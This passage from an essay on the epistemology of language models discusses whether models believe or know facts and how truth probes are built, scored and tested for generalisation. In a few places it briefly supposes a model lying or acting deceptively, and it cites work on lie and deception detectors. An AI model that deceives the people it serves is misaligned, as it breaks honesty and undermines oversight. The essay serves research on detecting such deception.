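We require accuracy because true beliefs should help to explain why the model does so well. But we can test accuracy only on settled claims, where it is hard to separate what is true from what is commonly said. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) relied on accuracy alone, and their probes did well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein also tested denials, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other denials.

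We can test a model's coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model can't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, a consistent set of marks may not track the truth. A novel in which Melbourne is the capital of Australia can be consistent, and a state that tracked what is true in the novel would still pass the test.

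Uniformity matters partly because it helps researchers. If a model marks sentences as true in the same way on every subject, a method developed on cities can reveal what the model believes about job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track the truth in a different way for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, so a lack of uniformity is weak evidence against belief. Uniformity doesn't establish belief either, since a model could mark whether a sentence is in English in the same way on every subject.

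Requiring that a network use a state before we call it a belief rules out states that have no effect on its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for the rain, and a researcher edits the internal state that marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as true so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. But a network can also use states that aren't beliefs about the world. For example, a state that marks "people" as plural leads the model to continue with "are" instead of "is", but it only represents grammar. It's also hard to say in advance how a belief should affect the output, because an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but say opposite things.

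All four standards come in degrees, and the more fully a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The bird classifier is fairly accurate, and its "bird" pattern affects the label. It does badly on coherence, because it can't represent "there is a bird or it is raining", and uniformity hardly applies to a network with one subject. If it has a belief at all, it has one only in a very weak sense. A language model could do much better, but whether it does depends on the model and the subject.

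### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they thought behaviour gave too little evidence. Economists measure how strongly people believe something by offering them bets, but a model can't spend money and may have no preference for it. Some philosophers, however, hold that to have beliefs is just to behave in a way that others can predict well by attributing those beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes this approach, following Daniel Dennett.

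A simple behavioural measure is to ask the model a yes-or-no question. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's degree of belief in p as

(probability of agreeing) / (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing).

If someone asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model gives a total probability of 0.60 to the ways of saying yes, 0.05 to the ways of saying no and the rest to other replies, its degree of belief is 0.60 / 0.65, or about 0.92, though this measure fails if the model lies.

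In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat each answer a model gives as only a rough sign of what it believes. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they used 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet. They assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, influenced all 16 answers, and that a higher number made a "yes" decision more likely. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

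The predictions worked well for the most capable models, putting pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. For example, they often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of how bad each error would be. The strongest models mostly treated the two alike. The test works even if a model doesn't care about money, as long as it follows the rule that the bet describes.

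Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A hospital program that calculated one risk score and compared it with different thresholds would pass the same test, and few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. The program lacks breadth, since it can't use its score to explain the risk to a relative or to plan a diet. Passing the test is good evidence of coherence across one kind of task, but a belief usually involves more than that.

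It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the network or to a particular conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes models' beliefs as much less stable than those of people or animals, because a change in the prompt easily alters them. Smolin and Wilder tested a related effect with two models. For each of 30 cases per area, they had the model write out its reasoning five separate times, then asked it repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in its answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so on uncertain questions like these, the belief belongs partly to the particular conversation. Answers about a well-known fact, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia, should vary much less, because the model can recall the fact without reasoning.

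### Whether reliable information is enough

Suppose a model does believe that Canberra is the capital, and that its belief is true and reliably produced. An internalist will still ask whether it has any reasons. Hila argues that language models have the kind of justification that reliabilists describe but not the reflective kind, and that only the reflective kind produces knowledge. The argument goes roughly as follows:

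1. To know something, one must be able to back it with reasons and recognise that they are good ones.
2. A model's answers are reliable because people have already checked much of what they wrote, and the model has no access to the grounds on which they did so.
3. So the model passes on what other people know without knowing it.

Hila's model for knowledge is a mathematician who understands the proof of a theorem. Someone who accepts the theorem because mathematicians do is relying on the mathematicians' understanding. Hila also argues that human knowledge grows because people reflect on the grounds for their beliefs and correct them, whereas a model that has learned from badly reasoned text will repeat the text's errors.

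An externalist can answer that this explains how people improve their knowledge, not what it takes to have it. A pupil who reads Pythagoras's theorem in a textbook and can't prove it still seems to know that it is true. Hila accepts that most of what anyone knows comes from schools, books and experts. On Hila's view, the whole community justifies this knowledge, because somebody in it has examined the reasons and everyone has a duty to assess their sources. But then the pupil's knowledge depends largely on other people's work, which the pupil may know nothing about. That is close to what externalists say, and a language model depends on other people's work in a similar way.

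The pupil can at least ask whether the textbook is trustworthy, but many adults have never questioned the source from which they learned that Canberra is Australia's capital. If the requirement for reasons implies that these adults don't know the capital, it is too strict. If a vague trust in their schooling satisfies it, the requirement is weak, and a chatbot can also generate the sentence "Encyclopedias agree about Canberra." The internalist would have to show that the adults' trust supports their belief in a way that the chatbot's sentence does not.

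Hila grants that networks have something like what Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which is true belief from a reliable source without reflection. So part of the dispute is about whether animal knowledge counts as knowledge. I think the externalist has the better case for plain facts such as capital cities, because we readily say that small children know them. But people expect more of someone who says they know that a disputed scientific claim is true.

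A weaker requirement would be that the model's confidence respond to evidence in the right way, even if the model can't reflect on it. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. When GPT-3.5 was given a passage supporting the right answer to a science question, its average stated confidence rose from 0.85 to 0.94, as it should. An irrelevant passage lowered its confidence to 0.71, though it should have had no effect. Explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory made GPT-3.5 more accurate on the science questions but hardly changed its stated confidence. The models responded to evidence, but not consistently to its quality.

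Hila's argument also applies less clearly to models that reason at length before answering. If a model writes out a proof and then states the theorem, the steps are in the text for it to use and check. Smolin and Wilder's result suggests that such reasoning affects what a model says afterwards. But it doesn't follow that the model recognises good reasons as good, and Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a justification can sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

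### Tacit knowledge

Another option is to credit networks with a more modest kind of knowledge. Budding uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. On this account, tacit knowledge of a rule requires more than behaving as if one followed the rule, but less than storing it explicitly, as a database does.

Suppose a network answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to questions about where tourist sights are. It could have memorised each question separately, or it could have one mechanism that handles every question about the Eiffel Tower. Its answers might be the same either way, but only the second network has tacit knowledge. Davies requires that

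1. the inputs and outputs have meanings,
2. a common mechanism produces the answers to all the questions that concern the same fact, and
3. those questions share some feature that brings the mechanism into play.

Davies thought that typical networks fail the third requirement. Such a network represents "coffee" by slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no exact feature. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough if they lead to similar processing. The main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of an early language model, GPT-J, to change individual facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The changes mostly carried over to paraphrases and left other facts unchanged, as one would expect if each fact had a common mechanism. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the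 model worked about as well, so Meng and colleagues may not have found where the facts were stored.

The second requirement helps to test whether a model has stored a fact or a set of verbal habits. A model that had to learn the same fact almost separately in English and Arabic would do badly on it. But none of the three requirements concerns truth. After the edit, GPT-J met them about as well as before, so it would tacitly "know" that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Budding also notes doubts about whether tacit knowledge involves belief, since people use their tacit grasp of grammar for little besides forming sentences, while a belief can serve many purposes. In Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, Budding acknowledges that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge. It helps to explain a model's behaviour, but an account of knowing facts can't use it in place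 of belief.

### Five definitions and a survey

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and asked philosophers and computer scientists how much they agreed with them. In the table, "agree" means a score of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "disagree" means 1 or 2.

| Knowledge is | What one would have to test in a model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
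|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | It is confident of the claim and all that follows from it, and of nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | It is confident of the claim, and one can trace this to a training document or to sound reasoning | 47% agree | 57% agree |
| Basic, with no further analysis | The claim is in its store of knowledge, if it has one | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
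| True belief from intellectual virtue | It holds the belief only because it aims at truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | It is probably right about the claim and its relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

Fierro and colleagues tried some of these tests on Llama 3, a small model from 2024. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. By the first definition, this contradiction meant that the model didn't know platypuses are mammals. It passed the second test by giving a sound explanation, and the last because mammals mostly don't lay eggs. The first definition is surely too strict, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they know, and plenty of people would give the same three answers.

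The test for justified true belief combines two different ideas. An internalist could accept sound reasoning as a justification. A link to a training document is closer to Goldman's causal condition, since the model needn't be able to find the document. Fierro and colleagues also credit the justified-true-belief definition to Nozick, whose account of knowledge doesn't mention justification.

They then asked about language models directly:

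| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they have knowledge in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The remaining respondents were undecided, thought the question was unclear, or gave some other answer. Most people in both groups accepted that something non-human could know things, though the question didn't exclude animals.

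These figures come from 105 volunteers, about 53 of them philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Fierro and colleagues recruited them through mailing lists and personal contacts, so they may not be typical of either profession. Among the computer scientists, the difference between 34% and 31% is one person. The wording may also have affected the results. The statement about true belief left out the requirement about what follows from a belief, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" put people off the definition based on prediction. The answers about current models refer to the models of 2024.

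Neither Dretske's account nor process reliabilism was among the five definitions. Some philosophers understand intellectual virtue as a reliable ability, which is close to reliabilism, but Fierro and colleagues used a version that requires the right motive. Respondents who thought a reliable connection to the fact was enough for knowledge had no matching definition to choose. We also can't tell how many of the philosophers who answered "no" about current models thought the models lacked reasons, and how many thought they had no beliefs.

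## What a probe measures

We can read a bird's direction directly from two numbers, but a layer of a language model produces thousands of numbers for each token, so researchers train probes to find patterns in them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) says this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. Much of it was about grammar, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb. Researchers now use the same method to look for truth.

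### From statements to a classifier

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, and "Canberra is the capital of Peru" is false.
2. Run each statement through the network without changing the network's weights.
3. Save the activations at one layer. Researchers usually take those for the last token, because attention can bring information there from all the earlier tokens.
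4. Using some of the statements, fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations.
5. Test the classifier on the remaining statements.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose a layer by comparing the distance between the groups of true and false statements with the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layer 12. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trained probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%. Its probes were most accurate in the middle layers, and linear probes did better than small neural networks.

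The commonest linear probe is logistic regression:

P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the list of activations and w is the list of the probe's weights, one for each activation. The product w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b shifts that total up or down. With activations of 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1, and b = −0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability of "true" is about 0.82. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. The list w also defines a direction in the space of activations. Moving along it raises the probability the probe assigns to "true", so researchers call it a truth direction.

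### Why mutual information is the wrong measure

One might say that a probe measures how much information the activations carry about truth. Harding (2023) makes this precise using mutual information in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. If half the statements are true, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about each label. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, its loss on that statement is log2(1/p) bits. If the average loss is 0.3 bits, the mutual information between activations and labels is at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits, apart from sampling error.

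A better probe gives a closer estimate. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, concluded that anyone who wants to measure mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. But they also showed that this makes probing nearly pointless. A network with fixed weights computes its activations from the sentence and nothing else, and processing a signal can't add information about its source. This is the data-processing inequality:

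I(label; activations) ≤ I(label; sentence).

If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations determine the sentence. The inequality then holds in the other direction too, so the activations carry exactly as much information about the label as the text does.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved this for the standard kind of language model in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). If the initial weights are random, the probability that two different prompts give exactly the same activations at the last token is zero, and ordinary training doesn't change this. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no exception. Their program recovers a prompt from the activations at one layer by trying each possible first token until one reproduces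 the recorded activations, then doing the same for the second token, and so on.

Truth is an extreme case. In the actual world, each unambiguous statement is either true or false, so the words of the statement fix its label. Once we are given the sentence, no uncertainty about the label remains, and

I(label; sentence) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

A reader who knows no geography would still be unsure, but mutual information does not depend on what a reader can work out. The activations therefore also carry the full bit, as they do in any network that produces different activations for different sentences. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing about Australia, carries as much information about the truth of these statements as the best language model does.

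A program could even extract that information by recovering the sentence from the random network's activations and looking up the capital in an atlas. It would always give the right label, but the geographical facts would come from the atlas.

Simple probes, which contain no store of facts, perform differently on trained and random networks. Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on activations for statements about animals, using both Llama-3.1-8B and a copy with random weights. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1.0 on the trained one. Training the network had made the labels much easier to extract without adding any information about them.

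### Random labels

Researchers had worried about this before Pimentel and colleagues stated it in terms of information. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman found that probes for grammar did surprisingly well on networks with random weights. A probe that can recognise a word can often learn its part of speech from the labels, without help from the network's training.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe could learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. The network can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

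"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more complex probe was hardly better on the real labels but far better at memorising the random ones.

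Pimentel and colleagues objected that this penalises memorisation, which is a large part of learning a language. The objection is fair for words but weaker for facts, because a probe that has memorised which city goes with Australia gives no evidence of what the network has stored.

Control tasks need some redesign before they can be used to test truth probes. If every statement had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new statements, so a truth probe would beat the control too easily. A better control would give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city. This would show how accurately a probe can predict labels just by recognising cities.

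A control should test for the specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

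### Counting the effort

Accuracy shows how well a probe does after training, but not how much training it needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both at once by treating the labels as a message. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

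Suppose there are 1,000 statements, half of them true. Alice sends Bob the first 100 labels at 1 bit each, and they both train identical probes on those 100 examples. If the probe gives each of the other 900 correct labels a probability of 0.9, each one takes log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15, bits to send. The whole message then takes about 237 bits. With a random network, the probe might learn nothing from the first 100 examples, and the message would take 1,000 bits. In practice, Alice and Bob retrain the probe several times as more labels arrive, so a pattern the probe can learn from a few examples gives a shorter message than one that takes thousands of examples to learn.

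Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with real and random parts of speech:

| Activations | Labels | Accuracy | Message length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, before any context | real | 93.7% | 173 |
| Single words, before any context | random | 96.3% | 302 |
| First layer with context | real | 97.5% | 96 |
| First layer with context | random | 91.9% | 515 |

For single words, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, so selectivity would be negative. But the probe needed far more examples to learn the random labels, and the message was longer. Message length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another test on parts of speech, replacing ELMo's weights above the word level with random ones lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the message grew from 192,000 bits to 294,000.

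### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. They start from an intercepted message in code. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it, but it is useless to anyone who can't. They therefore define information relative to a family V of decoders:

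I_V(activations → label) = H_V(label) − H_V(label | activations).

The first term on the right is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any decoder in V can reach without the activations, and the second is the lowest that any can reach with them. The difference is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible decoder. If V contains only logistic probes, it is the information a logistic probe can extract, which for Bao and colleagues' statements about animals is close to 1 bit in the trained network and close to 0 in the random one.

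Processing can increase usable information, as decoding the message does. This helps with one of Flint's problems. A computer that turns its pictures into a model of its surroundings has no more mutual information with those surroundings than one that just stores the pictures, but it can have more usable information about them. Similarly, a linear probe can't easily find a bird in the raw pixels of an image, but it may find one easily in the activations of a late layer of an image classifier.

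The researcher still has to choose the family of decoders. Harding suggests treating probes as stand-ins for the network's own later layers and giving them similar limits. A linear probe is a reasonable first choice, because a unit in the next layer also begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. But the researcher fits the probe's weights to the label, while the next layer's weights come from the network's own training. Usable information in this sense is therefore what the next layer could use with suitable weights, which may be more than it does use.

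A high score can also come from the choice of statements. If most of the false statements in a collection contain the word "not", a probe can do well by detecting that word. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score that simple features of the input allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The result is

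(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate and the ceiling is 100%. If the floor is 50%, the probe has covered 60% of the distance from floor to ceiling. If the floor is 75%, it has covered only 20%. Garg applied this idea to four well-known probing studies that had claimed to find internal representations of places on the map, the position in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and what kind of person the user is. Some of these claims held up when compared with a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

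The ceiling matters when the data change, because it can change too. In a network that Garg trained to combine the results of several studies, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still covered about the same share of the distance to the ceiling, so its lower score doesn't mean that the network had lost track of something.

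### Reading the output scores

Researchers can also train probes on a model's output. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns these scores into probabilities. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of coloured shapes to models that accept images and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The models had to answer in one word.

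They then trained linear probes to identify which of eight colours the object was. The best probe was right 85% of the time with the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, 84% with the scores of the top 30 to 40 tokens, and 14% with only the scores for "yes" and "no", barely better than the 12% expected by chance. The question sometimes named the colour, which would make the task easier, but the probes could also identify properties that the question didn't mention.

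Nearly all the information about the colour that a linear probe could read from the model's activations was also in the model's output scores, mostly in the scores of words the model was very unlikely to produce. The model needed none of this information to give a one-word answer. When a probe finds a fact in a network's activations, we can't assume that the fact is there because the task required it.

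### One world or many

All these methods improve the comparison between one statement and another, but Dretske's condition concerns a different comparison. It asks whether the internal state could have occurred if the fact had been otherwise. The table shows the difference, using a world in which Australia's government stayed in Melbourne:

| Statement | Our world | Melbourne world |
|---|---|---|
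| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | false |
| Melbourne is the capital of Australia | false | true |

A probe's training and test statements all come from the column for our world. The probe shows whether activations vary with truth as we move down that column. To test Dretske's condition, we would have to move across a row, keeping the statement the same and changing the world.

A network can do well on the first comparison and fail the second. Suppose a network responds only to whether a city's name sounds right for the country. It will separate "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" from "Tokyo is the capital of Peru", and a probe could use this to label most such statements correctly. But if Japan had made Osaka its capital, the network would respond to "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" in the same way. Including "Osaka is the capital of Japan" among the false statements would expose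 this shortcut. Harder statements generally help, but they can rule out only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

For the bird classifier, the two comparisons are nearly the same. Pictures with and without a bird were taken when the branch was in different states, so a probe that separates them is comparing situations in which the fact differs. This is the right kind of comparison, though the probe may still fall short of the certainty Dretske required. The difficulty arises for facts that stay the same throughout the experiment, such as Canberra's being the capital.

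The data-processing argument also changes when we compare worlds, because even mutual information can then separate a trained network from a random one. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has the same words in the Canberra world and the Melbourne world, so by itself it carries no information about which world is actual. A random network's activations carry none either, since the fact had no influence on its weights. A trained network's activations could carry up to 1 bit, because its weights depend on its training text, which would have been different in the Melbourne world.

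Researchers can easily change the world a prompt describes. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave a language model pairs of small invented worlds that differed in which of two unchosen paths continued. In an earlier test, a probe could have found the unchosen path by elimination, from the path the model chose. Sion therefore kept the choice the same in both worlds, along with the activations that identified the two paths. The probe then picked the right path 52.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Matched worlds can remove a shortcut that ordinary test items leave open. But Sion described these worlds in the prompt, so the method can't test a fact stored in the weights.

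For stored facts, researchers would have to change the training text. They could toss a coin for each of 100 countries and, for tails, rewrite every document as if another city were the capital. They would train one network on the original text and another on the rewritten text, starting from the same random weights. In each network, they would fit a probe to statements about other subjects, such as animals and chemical elements, and then apply it to statements about the capitals. If the probes' outputs followed the coin tosses, the activations would depend on which city was the capital in the training text, and not just on which names go well together.

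It wouldn't be enough to show that the two networks have different activations. Changing the text would slightly alter almost every weight, so even the sentence "Bananas are yellow" would produce different numbers in the two networks. Measured by mutual information, those numbers would carry information about capitals, much as the marks on Flint's computer case carried information. A simple probe fitted to other facts avoids this problem because it tests whether the network represents the altered capitals as true in the same way it represents other truths.

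Rewriting the text would be laborious, since related sentences such as "Parliament has met in Canberra since 1927" would also have to change. Slocum and colleagues carried out a partial version of the experiment when they implanted facts through further training instead of training a network from scratch. The full experiment would be simpler in an artificial world. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes small networks trained from scratch on sequences that pair 512 invented subjects with attributes. A rule fixes each subject's true attribute, and in the main experiment 99% of the pairings follow it. Researchers could change the rule for some subjects, train the network again and see whether a probe's classifications change to match.

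Even a perfect result would cover only part of the chain from the fact to the network. The researchers would write the alternative text themselves, so the experiment couldn't show that encyclopedias would have named Melbourne if the government had stayed there. For that, we have to rely on what we know about how people write and correct encyclopedias.

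## How far truth probes generalise

A probe can separate truths from falsehoods about animals and still fail on statements about capital cities. The activations it reads would then indicate truth only for a narrow range of statements, which is a weak kind of reliability. Researchers check how far a probe generalises by training it on one kind of statement and testing it on another.

### Training on five topics and testing on a sixth

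Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built most of the statements from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from hydrogen's row, and made the false version by replacing 1 with 34 from another row. They trained a small neural network on five topics to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, then tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

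On average, the probe was right 71% of the time with OPT-6.7b, an early model from Facebook, and 83% of the time with Llama 2 7B. The same kind of probe was right only 54% of the time with BERT, an older language model.

The probe wasn't simply measuring how probable the text was. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", but the probe scored the false sentence 0.03 for truth and the true one 0.62.

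The probe did less well on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. It classified about 70% of them as true, when only 49% were, and its accuracy was 64% at best. Azaria and Mitchell then used some of these sentences to adjust the threshold for counting a sentence as true, moving it from 0.5 to about 0.88. This raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. So a probe may rank new statements fairly well even when its threshold is wrong for them.

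### A search without labels

People can't label statements whose truth they don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a truth direction without using any labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
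2. Run both versions through the model and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from each "No" version, so that the probe can't just detect the last word.
4. Train a probe that gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and adjust it to make the loss as small as possible.

For each question, the loss is

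[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, Burns and colleagues' method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When they put some wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the method was detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give. Most of the other models weren't misled by the wrong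 answers, so their results couldn't provide the same evidence.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At one layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not", giving an average probability of 0.99 to sentences without a negation and 0.01 to sentences with one. Subtracting each group's average activation was meant to prevent this, but the probe was a small neural network, which can pick up differences that remain after the averages are equal.

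A low loss is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth, because many other properties can produce it. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" version of a question 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question mentions Australia, and does the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. Any other yes-or-no property of the questions would also give zero loss. So would a probe that always gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, which is why Burns and colleagues tried both ways of assigning "true" and "false" and reported the more accurate one.

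Testing for more kinds of consistency would exclude the property of mentioning Australia, but it still couldn't isolate truth, because a novel can be consistent too. The method therefore finds whichever consistent pattern is easiest to detect in the activations, which may not be truth.

### Negation and polarity

Probes trained with labels also did poorly on negated statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes only on statements without negation, the probes correctly classified just 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so these probes tended to reverse the labels.

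In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe and test. According to this account, activations vary with truth along two directions. One separates true from false whether or not the sentence is negated. The other depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence contains a "not", and it reverses for negated sentences. With made-up values of 1 and −1, the pattern is:

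| Statement | True? | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Canberra is the capital of Peru | no | −1 | −1 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Peru | yes | 1 | −1 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia | no | −1 | 1 |

If the training data contain only sentences like the first two, both directions predict the label perfectly, and the probe may use either. Suppose it gives the general direction a weight of 1 and the polarity-dependent direction a weight of 2. The four scores are then 3, −3, −1 and 1, so the probe misclassifies both negated sentences. If the training data also included negated sentences, the probe would learn to ignore the polarity-dependent direction.

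Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. From layer 4 onwards in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated sentences was about 0, so it nearly always scored a false sentence above a true one. By the middle layers it handled negation well. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, where the two directions account for about equal shares of the variation connected with truth. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction pattern belongs to a stage in the model's processing rather than being a general feature of how models represent truth.

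The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of their model. They also used an older model and a more complex probe, either of which might have contributed to the failures.

### Topics, wording and difficulty

Simple probes on newer models transfer much better between subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four.

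This success casts doubt on the idea that the probe detects truth. One of the fictional statements that counted as true was that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which never actually happened. A probe that groups this statement with a true one about the boiling point of water is responding to something broader than truth about the actual world, perhaps whether a statement fits the relevant body of text.

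Probes also transfer poorly to statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used sentences claiming that exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on such sentences had an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although both tasks require the same geographical facts.

Truth directions also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Adding an instruction to assess the statement could also improve transfer. Without one, a probe trained on sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, transferred poorly to facts about cities, but with one it reached an average AUROC of 0.96. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) likewise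 concludes that models' representations of truth depend on superficial features of a statement's presentation.

Probes generally generalise better with larger models, but the improvement can look more impressive than it is. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on sentences saying that one number was larger than another, and tested them on sentences saying that one was smaller. Accuracy was 7% with Llama-2-13B and 55% with Llama-2-70B. Garg found that a classifier trained on the words alone scored 0% on the same test, presumably because a large number at the start suggests "true" in the training set and "false" in the test set. The larger model's probe avoided this error, but it was hardly better than guessing.

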